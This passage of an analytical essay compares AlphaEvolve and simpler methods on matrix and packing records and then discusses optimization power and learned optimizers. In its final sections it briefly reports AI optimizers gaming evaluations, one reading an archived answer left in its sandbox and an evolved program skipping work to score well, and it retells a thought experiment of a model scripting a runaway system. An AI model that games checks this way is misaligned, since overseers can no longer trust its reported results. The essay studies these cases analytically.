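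Kauers and Wood also used AlphaEvolve's schemes as starting points for new searches. Every improvement they found this way also turned up in a search from a different starting point, so at least for these formats, later progress did not depend on AlphaEvolve's schemes.

So far, the evidence that AlphaEvolve did something other methods could not do is strongest for its 4 × 4 record. Flip-graph searches usually work modulo 2 and convert the result to ordinary numbers afterwards. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme contains halves, and dividing by 2 is impossible in arithmetic modulo 2, so a search modulo 2 can't find it. Kauers and Wood tried arithmetic modulo 3 and modulo 5, where halves exist, and found no improvements for any format. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) found new schemes that need halves by searching modulo 3, but these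 are for matrices with a special structure. A flip-graph search might still find a 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications that works for ordinary numbers.

### Davis's doubts about AlphaEvolve

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, questioned the value of the 48-multiplication scheme. He mainly objected that it uses complex numbers even when both matrices are real. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he calculated that the scheme needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, depending on how many of the 48 products are complex. He also noted that when the scheme is applied recursively to large n × n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.792, compared with about n^2.37 for the best theoretical methods, which are useless in practice.

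The objection about complex numbers was reasonable at the time but no longer applies. As Kauers and Wood recount, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme in 2025. Their version multiplies real matrices with 48 real multiplications, though it still needs halves. They also removed the complex numbers from the 3 × 4 × 7 scheme, which uses 63 multiplications. So the record doesn't depend on complex numbers, although they may have made it easier for the optimizer to find. The final step for real matrices was human algebra applied to a machine-made scheme, much as people had built on FunSearch's symmetric set.

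The claim of a first improvement in 56 years needs a qualification that Novikov and colleagues put in a footnote. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they cannot multiply larger matrices by working on blocks. One goes back to an identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)-x_1x_2-y_1y_2.$$

The last two products depend on only one matrix each, so one can compute them once per row or column and reuse them. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. This method for matrices of numbers was available before Strassen's paper appeared. The identity requires *xy* to equal *yx*, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't require this, so it also works on blocks of larger matrices, where it improves on Strassen's.

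Davis's other complaints bear more directly on credit. AlphaEvolve has many settings, from the wording of prompts to the stages of evaluation, and finding good ones can take experience and a lot of trial and error. He asked the team to publish the human time, number of settings tried and computing used for each result, for failures as well as successes. Georgiev and colleagues later gave some of this information for their mathematical problems, but no such account exists for the matrix results.

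He did, however, call the drop from millions of model samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected", and he wanted to know how the team had achieved it. For matrix multiplication, the inner optimizer probably explains part of the drop. Each sample from the model is a program that makes a long series of numerical adjustments from each of many starting points, so much of the trial and error no longer requires a call to the model.

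### Splitting the result four ways

The inner optimizer contributed most directly to the 48-multiplication scheme, since it chose the 2,304 weights. The language model never had to propose a decomposition, and nothing suggests that it could have. But people had supplied an optimizer of this type at the start, and Smirnov's similar methods had not found the scheme, so the discovery depended on some combination of a better optimizer and more computing.

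The model and the loop produced the better optimizer together: the model supplied a wide range of techniques as working code, and the loop found which combinations worked for this tensor. A specialist in numerical optimization would recognize most of the techniques. The ablation without evolution and the 15 successive changes both suggest that the loop was important, more clearly than in many of the circle-packing experiments, where one good program was often enough. The small-model ablation suggests that the model's quality mattered too. With only three runs per version and no usable scale for the gaps between versions, there is no good basis for saying whether the model or the loop mattered more.

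Computing power is the hardest part to assess, because Novikov and colleagues published neither the budget nor the starting optimizer's own results. If that optimizer, with tuned settings and the same total computing time, also reached 48, most of the credit now given to the model and the loop would belong to the hardware. Smirnov's decade of results suggests this is unlikely, but his methods and machines were different. The experiment would take fairly little computing compared with an AlphaEvolve search, since it would need no model calls and could stop as soon as one start succeeded.

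The answer also differs between formats. For 3 × 4 × 8 and 3 × 5 × 7, random walks that use neither a language model nor a numerical optimizer have found better schemes than AlphaEvolve did, so AlphaEvolve mainly reached earlier what a simpler method could also reach. For 4 × 4 matrices, no other method has yet independently produced a scheme with 48 multiplications that works on blocks of ordinary numbers, so the evolved optimizer still seems to have made the difference there.

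## The packing results against repeated sampling and standard solvers

Several simpler methods have equaled or beaten AlphaEvolve on packing problems, but they fall far short of it on one of the hardest. No simpler method has yet matched its evolved optimizer for 4 × 4 matrices.

### The 26-circle record

The 26-circle problem asks for the largest possible sum of radii in a unit square, and the circles may have different sizes. An obvious attempt puts 25 equal circles in a 5 × 5 grid and a small one in a gap between four of them, which gives

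$$25\times 0.1+0.1(\sqrt2-1)\approx 2.54142.$$

In Ishibashi and colleagues' tests, OpenEvolve scored exactly 2.54142 with the more expensive model. It scored 2.541 in a separate trial by Gideoni and colleagues. Both searches probably found nothing better than this grid.

Erich Friedman's website of packing records listed a sum of 2.634 in 2012. AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve to 2.63598, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). Other LLM-guided systems reached almost the same sum. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports 2.63597, and *GigaEvo* (2025) gives a rounded 2.636. The 2012 record had already covered 98 percent of the distance from the grid to the current best.

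Gains this small could come from the way evaluators test for overlaps. OpenEvolve's evaluator accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁶, ShinkaEvolve's accepts 10⁻⁷ and AlphaEvolve's accepts none. To see what a tolerance is worth, suppose a packing may break every limit by ε. Shrinking each radius by ε/2 removes the overlaps and leaves a valid packing in a square with sides of 1 + ε. If the true best sum is about 2.636, the tolerance can therefore add at most

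$$26\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+2.636\,\varepsilon\approx 15.6\,\varepsilon.$$

An overlap tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶ can add 0.000016 to a packing's score. ShinkaEvolve's improvement over AlphaEvolve was nearly eight times as large, so ShinkaEvolve did find a better packing. FM Agent and ShinkaEvolve differ by only 0.000009, which a looser overlap test could produce by itself.

When different search loops stop at nearly the same value, they have probably reached the best packing or one that is very hard to improve. Nobody has proved which. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, derive a simple upper limit from the fact that the circles can't cover more area than the square:

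$$\sum_i r_i\le\sqrt{n\sum_i r_i^2}\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}}.$$

For 26 circles the limit is 2.877, about 9 percent above the record.

The successful programs also all use numerical optimization. FM Agent's program pushes the circles apart with a repulsive force, then adjusts their centers under a heavy penalty for overlaps. In one OpenEvolve project, the model ended up writing the task as an optimization problem and calling a standard solver from SciPy, a free Python library. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) call this curious in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, because they had been giving such problems to solvers directly.

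### Solvers without a language model

Berthold's team used two general-purpose solvers, the open-source SCIP and the commercial Xpress. Some of the team work for FICO, the company that sells Xpress. For circle packing, they asked the solver to maximize the sum of the radii under two conditions. Each center must lie at least one radius away from every side of the square, and any two centers must be at least as far apart as their two radii added together. With 26 circles, there are 78 numbers to choose (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) and 325 pairs of circles to keep apart. People write only this description, and the solver does the rest.

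The solver first improves many random arrangements. It then divides the possibilities into regions, calculates a limit on how good a packing in each region could be, and discards regions that can't beat the best packing so far. A typical run in the later paper took a little over four hours on a single processor thread. Solvers normally tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, so Berthold and colleagues adjusted the final packings until they passed a test with zero tolerance. For AlphaEvolve's problems, they used its published checking code.

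| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.635863 | 2.635916 |
| 32 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 16 points in the plane, squared distance ratio (lower is better) | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in space, squared distance ratio (lower is better) | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, side length (lower is better) | 3.93010 | 3.92485 |
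| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, side length (lower is better) | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

The value for 26 circles comes from a FICO web page promoting Xpress. It beats AlphaEvolve's packing but not ShinkaEvolve's. The two research papers don't include it among their improvements, so the evidence from solvers is better for 32 circles and for hexagons. The hexagon results often took only minutes with default settings. But the solvers don't always have the best hexagon result, since the program Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved for 11 hexagons reached 3.9245.

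FICO also advertises that its solver, unlike AlphaEvolve, can prove a solution optimal or bound how far from optimal it might be. For these circle packings, the proven limits are too loose to help much. Berthold and colleagues call their basic model very weak in this respect. Its limit typically starts at *n*/2, or 13 for 26 circles, which is why they added the area inequality. The solvers have beaten AlphaEvolve at finding packings, but they haven't proved the new ones optimal.

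These results show that standard solvers can beat AlphaEvolve on these problems without a language model once someone has written down the equations, but not that solvers would have set the records first. Berthold and colleagues started after AlphaEvolve's scores were published, and they chose problems with compact descriptions. They credit LLM-guided work with drawing attention to problems that optimization researchers hadn't revisited recently. The 2.634 record from 2012 may have lasted partly because few people with modern solvers had tried to beat it.

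### Nine problems at $20 each

Standard solvers replace both the language model and the search loop. Gideoni and colleagues kept the language model but simplified the loop, and tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems.

Both simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeated sampling drew 2,000 programs per problem. Sequential conditioned sampling made six separate attempts, each with ten generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, every prompt included three randomly chosen programs that had run successfully in the previous generation, along with their scores. ShinkaEvolve ran once per problem, for 500 to 800 generations. It mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro with two cheaper Gemini models, and the team adjusted some of its settings because the defaults weren't competitive. For the main comparison, the team counted only what each method produced with its first $20. Programs from the simple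 methods could run for up to five minutes, which is plenty of time for an inner optimizer.

In the table, an arrow after the problem's name shows whether higher or lower scores are better.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
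| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
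| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and AlphaEvolve on two. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve on four. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that simple methods are competitive with much more complicated ones.

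For ShinkaEvolve, that conclusion seems right, though the counts include two problems on which it tied with both simple methods. On the other seven, sequential conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve four times and lost three times, while repeated sampling won twice and lost five times. If two methods each had an even chance of winning each problem, a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen 45 percent of the time. Nine problems with one ShinkaEvolve run each are too few to rank the methods.

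Because sequential conditioned sampling doesn't favor high scores, its near tie with ShinkaEvolve suggests that selecting by score during the search added little on these problems. But some of ShinkaEvolve's budget went to weaker models, which may have canceled out a benefit from selection. A cleaner test would use the same single model for both methods.

The $20 searches all look less impressive when compared with the records before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve improved on all nine records, ShinkaEvolve and sequential conditioned sampling on four each, and repeated sampling on two. None of the three $20 searches beat the old record on the first autocorrelation inequality, minimum overlap, sums and differences, or the kissing number. The simple methods equaled AlphaEvolve mainly on problems where a small budget was enough to set a new record.

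AlphaEvolve's budget for these problems isn't public, but it was probably much larger. When Gideoni and colleagues spent more than $20 generating programs, sequential conditioned sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, but its score on sums and differences rose only to 1.1216, still below the old record. A simple loop can go further with a larger budget. Beck and colleagues' hill climber beat AlphaEvolve on minimum overlap after about 36,000 samples.

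### Kissing spheres in 11 dimensions

The widest gap in the table is in the kissing problem, which concerns how many equal spheres fit around a central one. In the plane, six coins fit around a seventh, and in three dimensions, 12 spheres fit around a central one. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their directions from the center are at least 60 degrees apart. Mathematicians know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026).

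In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres before AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The two simple methods each reached 438, which beat ShinkaEvolve's 402 but was 154 short of the old record. OpenEvolve reached only 348 in a separate trial. Since both simple methods stopped at the same number, they may have found the same standard arrangement. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often list the vectors directly and, at least in their first answers, don't try to extend known constructions.

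It is unclear whether AlphaEvolve started from the known arrangement of 592 spheres. If it started from nothing, it rediscovered a great deal of structure that the $20 searches missed. That would be a considerable achievement, since Gemini 3 Pro struggled to reproduce the arrangement even from the original article in Kravatskiy and colleagues' test. If AlphaEvolve started from the known arrangement, it only had to add one sphere. That can still be hard, because a tightly constrained arrangement may have no room for another sphere until the search rearranges a whole group of them. Starting sequential conditioned sampling from the 592 spheres would show how much of the gap is due to the starting point, but nobody seems to have reported such a test.

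The formulation may also have helped. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes asking AlphaEvolve for a fixed number of vectors and placing a sphere in each direction. Fixing the number lets an evaluator give partial credit for smaller overlaps. GigaEvo used a whole-number vector formulation, also taken from AlphaEvolve, in 12 dimensions. It matched the established figure of 840 but did not exceed it.

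The lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions later rose from 593 to 604 through EinsteinArena, where autonomous agents submit solutions, inspect one another's intermediate results and build on them. AlphaEvolve's arrangement was therefore not near-optimal, whereas the circle packings seem to be. The gain of 11 spheres is consistent with the evidence that storing and extending earlier solutions matters, but EinsteinArena also differs from AlphaEvolve in its models, its budget and probably much else.

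*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* claims new lower bounds in 19 dimensions from another autonomous investigation. It also describes PackingStar, which uses reinforcement learning to fill in a table of the angles between spheres and reports new constructions in dimensions 25 to 31. Automated methods other than program search can therefore also make progress on kissing numbers.

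The solver results for circles don't carry over easily to this problem. Describing 593 spheres in 11 dimensions directly takes 6,523 coordinates, with 175,528 pairs to keep apart, compared with 78 numbers and 325 pairs for the circles. Berthold and colleagues don't report trying the sphere problem.

### Online bin packing

FunSearch's packing result is a rule for placing items rather than a single arrangement. It applies to online bin packing, the task Peng and colleagues used to test their agents. Two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each bin a priority based on the item's size and the bin's remaining room.

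The main test drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution. FunSearch trained on lists of 5,000 items, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the resulting rules on lists of 10,000. Over ten runs, the rules used an average of 0.44 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90 percent for best fit and 4.20 percent for first fit. The rules from all ten runs beat both standard rules, so luck played a much smaller part than in the search for the 512-element cap set. But the FunSearch ablations cover only admissible sets and cap sets, so they don't show whether the model or the loop was responsible for the bin packing results.

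The comparison also let FunSearch learn from examples with the same distribution of item sizes as the test, whereas best fit uses the same rule for every distribution. The difference between 0.44 and 3.90 percent therefore reflects the value of tailoring a rule to a known size distribution as well as the quality of the search.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested how well such rules work on other data by comparing five LLM-evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, with five standard ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit did best overall. The FunSearch rule that uses a list of thresholds, trained on uniformly distributed item sizes, came second. The FunSearch rule trained on Weibull sizes had the highest average excess on every dataset and won only one problem. This doesn't contradict the original result, since the rule was made for a particular distribution,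 but best fit would do much better on other data.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the rules succeed. In one of FunSearch's tests, bins hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100, so no later item can fill a gap of, say, 15 units. FunSearch's rule accepts a gap of up to 7 units as a small loss. Otherwise it uses only bins that would still have more than 21 units free, or it opens a new one. Best fit has no such restriction and often leaves gaps of intermediate size. An agent in Peng and colleagues' experiments identified the same kind of waste by measuring it.

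The Weibull rule follows a similar principle but was much harder to understand. It subtracts the score of the preceding bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its decisions item by item with those of another rule before they noticed that it avoids leaving gaps below about 20 units, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They therefore dispute, at least for this program, Romera-Paredes and colleagues' claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable.

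They then wrote a simpler rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If the item would leave a gap of at most *a* in some bin, the rule puts it where the gap would be smallest. Otherwise, it uses a standard rule to choose among bins that would have a gap of at least about *b*. If there are none, it opens a new bin.

| Item sizes | Thresholds | Fewer bins than best fit | Fewer bins than FunSearch's rule |
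|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% |
| Weibull | *a* = 1, *b* = 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% |

All their experiments, including the tuning, run within a few minutes on a laptop. The thresholds can be retuned for other distributions if small items are rare and the list is long. On short lists, opening new bins to avoid hard-to-fill gaps doesn't save bins overall. Best fit beats FunSearch's rule when there are fewer than 90 items with sizes drawn from a uniform distribution.

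The simpler rule shows that the problem was easier than FunSearch's large search suggests. But Herrmann and Pallez had FunSearch's programs to study, and they admit that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find one. They found no earlier research on these distributions and suspect nobody had considered them important. In that case, FunSearch beat standard rules on a question that specialists hadn't tried to answer.

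### Dividing the credit for the packing results

In circle packing, most of the credit belongs to the formulation and to numerical optimization. The language model's main contribution was to identify a standard method that would work and write the code for it, and a person can replace that contribution with a short set of equations. The search loop helped with the final digits, but sequential conditioned sampling also beat AlphaEvolve's score, and repeated sampling reached the current record when the prompt included a function for computing the radii. The only published improvements from 2.63592 to 2.63598 come from LLM-guided searches, but a longer solver run might also make that step, so these results don't show that it requires a language model.

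For the kissing number, too little is known about AlphaEvolve's starting point and budget to divide the credit. Removing evolution in an ablation lowered AlphaEvolve's score, which suggests that the loop contributed. ShinkaEvolve's poor results suggest that a sophisticated loop isn't enough on a small budget. When a model builds on a published arrangement, much of the credit for its score also belongs to the mathematicians who found it.

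The largest advantage over best fit in bin packing probably came from people choosing to train and test on a known distribution. The model and the loop then reliably found a good rule without being told about awkward gaps. Someone who had thought of the two thresholds could have tuned them without the model or the loop, but there is no record of anyone doing so before FunSearch.

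## Where the optimization power sits

The cap sets, matrix schemes and packings depended on different parts of the systems that found them, but in each case the system picked a very good answer out of an enormous number of worse ones. Optimization power measures how far the system had to narrow the possibilities. Where this power sits matters because a part that does a lot of optimizing might also have goals or make plans of its own.

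### Counting in bits

The usual definition comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One ranks all possible outcomes by preference and works out the chance that an unoptimized process would do at least as well as the outcome achieved. The optimization power behind outcome *x*, in bits, is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(y\succeq x)},$$

where *y* is the outcome of the unoptimized process.

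The answer depends heavily on what counts as unoptimized. Cap sets in two dimensions are small enough to check this by hand. The nine vectors have 512 subsets, and 54 of these are cap sets of the largest possible size, four. Compared with picking a subset at random, finding one of the 54 takes 3.2 bits of optimization. But FunSearch's skeleton builds a cap set of four vectors with any priority function, because three vectors that are not on a line always leave room for a fourth. Compared with picking a priority function at random, finding one that large therefore takes no bits.

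A reader raised a similar problem in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Only two strings of ten million bits alternate between 0 and 1 throughout, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings of that length encode a pleasant song, so producing a song takes fewer bits, although it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. Someone testing random strings against a black box would find it harder to produce than the song. FunSearch benefits from the same effect, because regular cap sets are rare among all sets but common among the outputs of short programs.

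Yudkowsky also pointed out that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their optimizing once, while the program had to optimize in every game. AlphaEvolve's matrix program has the same two levels. The program chose 2,304 weights, and even if each weight could take only nine values, there would be about 7,300 bits' worth of possible settings. An unknown number of these settings are correct schemes, so 7,300 bits is a ceiling on the program's optimization power under that assumption. AlphaEvolve chose the program from thousands of candidates, and a single choice among 4,000 is worth only about 12 bits. These 12 bits can't be treated as a share of the 7,300, because they measure a choice among programs rather than among weight settings.

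### Selecting and steering

Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky's measure leaves out the number of trials. A system that finds a cap set after a million attempts gets the same score as one that finds it on its first. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that selection and control are different kinds of optimization. In selection, a process constructs many candidates and gets a score for each, and only the final choice matters. In control, a process gets one path and can't go back, so every step matters. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile.

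A FunSearch run is mostly selection, but Codey's part is closer to control, because the model writes each function from beginning to end and the evaluator scores only the finished version. The search loop also involves some control. Demski notes that a good search algorithm has to choose what to test next, and that every test uses resources. He classes the multi-armed bandit, which ShinkaEvolve uses to choose between models, as a control problem for much the same reason.

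Demski's distinction helps explain how these systems have changed. The less computation a test takes, he writes, the more a search can rely on brute force. FunSearch could run a million short tests, while AlphaEvolve runs fewer and longer ones, and ShinkaEvolve fewer still. With fewer tests, the search depends more on choosing good candidates to test, which the model does through its edits and the loop does through its choice of parents.

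There is also a limit to what selection can add. Keeping the best of *n* draws adds at most log₂ *n* bits. A loop that selects in stages, with *nᵢ* draws at stage *i*, can contribute up to

$$\sum_i \log_2 n_i.$$

Five successive improvements that each take 100 draws contribute 33 bits, while the best of 500 independent draws contributes at most 9.

When Gideoni and colleagues gave their model a function for computing the radii, repeated sampling matched the 26-circle record with 1,000 programs, so choosing among the programs contributed at most 10 bits. If matching the record means fixing each of the 52 center coordinates to one part in 100,000, it takes about 770 bits, after allowing for the square's symmetry and the circles being interchangeable. Nearly all the narrowing must then have happened inside the individual programs, most of it presumably in the numerical optimization they ran.

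The limit is much less informative for a loop with many stages. A million samples in 1,000 stages could in principle contribute 10,000 bits, which is more than most of these problems need. In that case, only an experiment can show how much selection contributed.

### Which parts count as optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Producing good results isn't enough to qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the person who designed it did the optimizing.

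| Part | What it searches | Where the objective is | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and evaluator, with random edits | Programs | The evaluator's score | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix program | Weights | Its loss function | Yes |
| Codey writing one function | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Coding agent with test tools | Programs it tries | Its instructions and test results | Yes, counting the tools and transcript |
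| Whole system | Programs | The evaluator's score | Yes |

The loop counts as an optimizer only together with the evaluator, because it needs scores to select candidates. It is unclear whether the proposer is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that researchers can't easily tell whether a neural network searches internally, partly because they understand so little of what happens inside one. Codey's useful suggestions don't settle the question, because the network might produce them by search or by heuristics it learned in training.

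Codey may still steer the results even if it doesn't search. Demski criticized the definition for leaving out control. A plant achieves complicated results in a complicated environment without representing a target anywhere, and he thinks such systems deserve study too. He doesn't claim to have a precise definition, and says he is probably still somewhat confused about the distinction.

### Four answers

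FunSearch fits well with the view that the loop holds the objective and the model only suggests edits. The same unmodified Codey wrote functions for cap sets and for bin packing, and people changed what the system optimized by changing the code around the model. The separation is less clean in AlphaEvolve, because the model's prompt contains scores, instructions and sometimes background reading. Knowing where the objective is also doesn't show whether the model or the loop narrows the search more. When random edits replaced Codey, FunSearch had the same objective but never completed the large admissible set.

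How much a model contributes also depends on how many of the proposals it writes, so a model that seems to contribute little may just have been used rarely. Jain and colleagues tested this on a third spacecraft problem, controlling which way the craft points. When a language model wrote about one proposal in five, none of their four models detectably beat CMA-ES, a standard numerical optimizer. Claude Opus 5.5 beat CMA-ES when it wrote every proposal, but another model did worse writing every proposal than writing about one in five.

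Others credit the model's learned sense of what a plausible program looks like. The cap-set experiments give a rough estimate of its value. FunSearch's best run passed the highest result from random edits with less than a five-hundredth as many programs, an advantage of at least nine bits. The comparison favors the model, because it sets one lucky run against the random edits as a group. The figure is also far below the thousands of bits one might expect from comparing working code with random characters, because random edits to valid code already avoid most of the nonsense.

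Gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer, shaped the model's sense of plausibility before the search began. It drew on an enormous amount of code that people had written and kept because it was useful. So if the model's prior knowledge explains a result, part of the explanation is the work of programmers who wrote that code for purposes unrelated to cap sets.

The symmetry that people imposed on the 15-dimensional admissible set cut the number of two-way choices from 30,030 to 455, which removed 29,575 bits from the search space. But the size of a search space is a poor guide to difficulty. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made the general point that enlarging the space often makes a problem no harder. The symmetry also ruled out most of the full sets, so how much credit it earns the people who set up the problem depends on how much it raised the proportion of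 good sets among those that remained, which nobody has measured.

Expertise can beat search. In the spacecraft-pointing problem, a hand-tuned control law was guaranteed for errors up to 126.9 degrees, higher than the median result of every search method, although Jain and colleagues deliberately started the searches from weak designs and allowed each only 120 proposals. But people had the tensor formulation for matrix multiplication and the equations for circle packing for years without finding the recent records. In those cases, setting up the problem made the discovery possible, but it still took a lot of searching.

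Parts of the system can optimize on their own. A loop with random edits optimizes without a language model, a packing solver optimizes without either, and AlphaEvolve's matrix program can go on finding schemes after the search that produced it has ended. So the last answer, that only the whole system optimizes, is wrong, but its conclusion that it makes no sense to assign shares is right. Lewontin's reasons about genes and environment apply here too. Measuring optimization in bits doesn't avoid the problem, because each level of the system has its own set of possibilities and its own baseline, and the figures don't add up to a total that one could divide.

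These answers conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions: where the objective is, where good guesses come from, how large the problem is and how to divide the credit. For the published FunSearch and AlphaEvolve results, the best-supported claim is that the evaluator contained the objective that decided which programs survived. The evidence doesn't show that the model did most of the narrowing in general. The model contributed a lot in some circle-packing runs, where an early program contained the right numerical method, and less in the search for the first large admissible sets.

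### Power without goals

A goal here means an outcome that a system represents and chooses its actions to bring about. FunSearch with random edits shows that a process can optimize even when the part that makes the proposals has no goal. The mutation program has no information about cap sets and makes no predictions, but large sets accumulate because the loop keeps whatever the evaluator scores well. No part of the system plans, but it is still an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because the score is explicit.

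A language model with no goals of its own could also write a powerful optimizer. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) illustrates this with a story about a text-predicting model that has no goals and no memory between uses. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them. Asked for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. In the story, these programs go on to write and coordinate more programs until they form a dangerous system. The model wrote the script because training had made it good at answering questions, and the script was a good answer to the user's question.

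The story is a thought experiment, and its ending depends on the generated code working far better than such code usually does. But AlphaEvolve is a real and harmless example of the first step. Its language models wrote about 150 lines that turned an ordinary optimizer into one that found the 48-multiplication scheme. The finished program has its own objective, the loss function, which it minimizes without the language model. The models could have produced this result without wanting fewer multiplications or knowing which edits would work. One of the edits seems to do something quite different from what its comment describes.

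A system's optimization power does not measure how far its language model plans ahead, because a proposer may need only a brief prediction about one piece of code. Still, agency and optimization power are not completely independent. A critic commenting on Veedrac's Alignment Forum post called the idea that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power" clearly false for any reasonable definitions. To choose a script because it will probably produce paperclips, a model has to predict what the script would do, which takes a small amount of planning. Veedrac concedes this, writing that the decision embodied "some core shards of consequentialism".

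Cheating on a test is also weaker evidence of goals than it appears. AdaEvolve's best scheduling program skipped nearly all its transactions in some workloads, but a loop that selects by score would keep such a program even if the trick arose by accident. Jain and colleagues report a case that is harder to explain this way. In their experiments, language models ran the whole search, and one of these optimizers read an archived answer when its sandbox allowed it. It chose to read the file before any score could reward that choice. It could still have been looking through the available files as a matter of routine, and judging that would require reading the transcript.

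### Whether a model that replaces the loop must search

The best argument on the other side starts from the limit on selection. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt when a typical guess would have needed 60 bits of luck. No outside loop selected anything, so the possible answers must have been narrowed down in training or while the model worked on the problem. Training can't have prepared a specific answer to a problem nobody had solved, so the model must have searched for the answer itself.

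Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model that supports the last step. Training has a total of *P* bits of optimization to spend on *N* kinds of problem, each of which needs its own method. It can spend *f*(*x*) of those bits on making the network able to carry out *x* bits of search when it runs, and divide the rest among the problems. Each problem then receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. As an invented example, let *P* be a million and let a 50-bit search ability cost 100,000. With 1,000 kinds of problem, the network does slightly better without the ability, getting 1,000 bits per problem instead of 950. With 100,000 kinds, it gets 10 bits per problem without the ability and 59 with it. Language models train on an extremely wide range of problems, so on this argument they should learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues add that networks with ways to store and recall intermediate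 results are more likely to do so, and today's models can write long notes to themselves as they work.

They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For mathematics, the most doubtful is that each problem needs a completely different method, because many solutions apply a known technique to a new problem. In Ono Filho's experiments, Claude Opus 5 beat a published result in its first generation by applying a standard numerical optimizer. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from earlier in 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Finding such a connection may take very broad knowledge and little search.

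A model may also search visibly, by writing down an approach, testing it, reading the error and trying another. Its notes and tools are then part of the search. The coding agents tested by Peng and colleagues worked this way, which moved search from the outer loop into the agents' working sessions and left the loop less to do. Searching this way doesn't require a hidden planning process inside the network, although it doesn't rule one out.

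Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building explicit search into a system reduces the benefit of learning to search internally. This can't have affected Codey, which was trained before FunSearch used it. It could matter for systems such as ThetaEvolve, which train the model during the search. Nobody seems to have tested whether models trained inside a loop search less internally.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide whether the model searches for solutions or only remembers them. If one long attempt succeeds more often than many short ones with the same total compute, the model is building on its own intermediate results and not just drawing on memory. Transcripts can show how many approaches it tried and dropped, though written reasoning may leave out much of what the network computes. Direct evidence of internal search would have to come from the network itself. For example,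 researchers might find that it represents several candidate solutions with estimates of their quality, and that altering an estimate changes which solution it writes.

Evidence about goals would have to be different, because a model can search hard for a proof and still pursue no goal after the task ends. One could change the objective halfway through a session and see whether the model keeps pursuing the old one, or offer a forbidden route to a higher score and see whether the model takes it.

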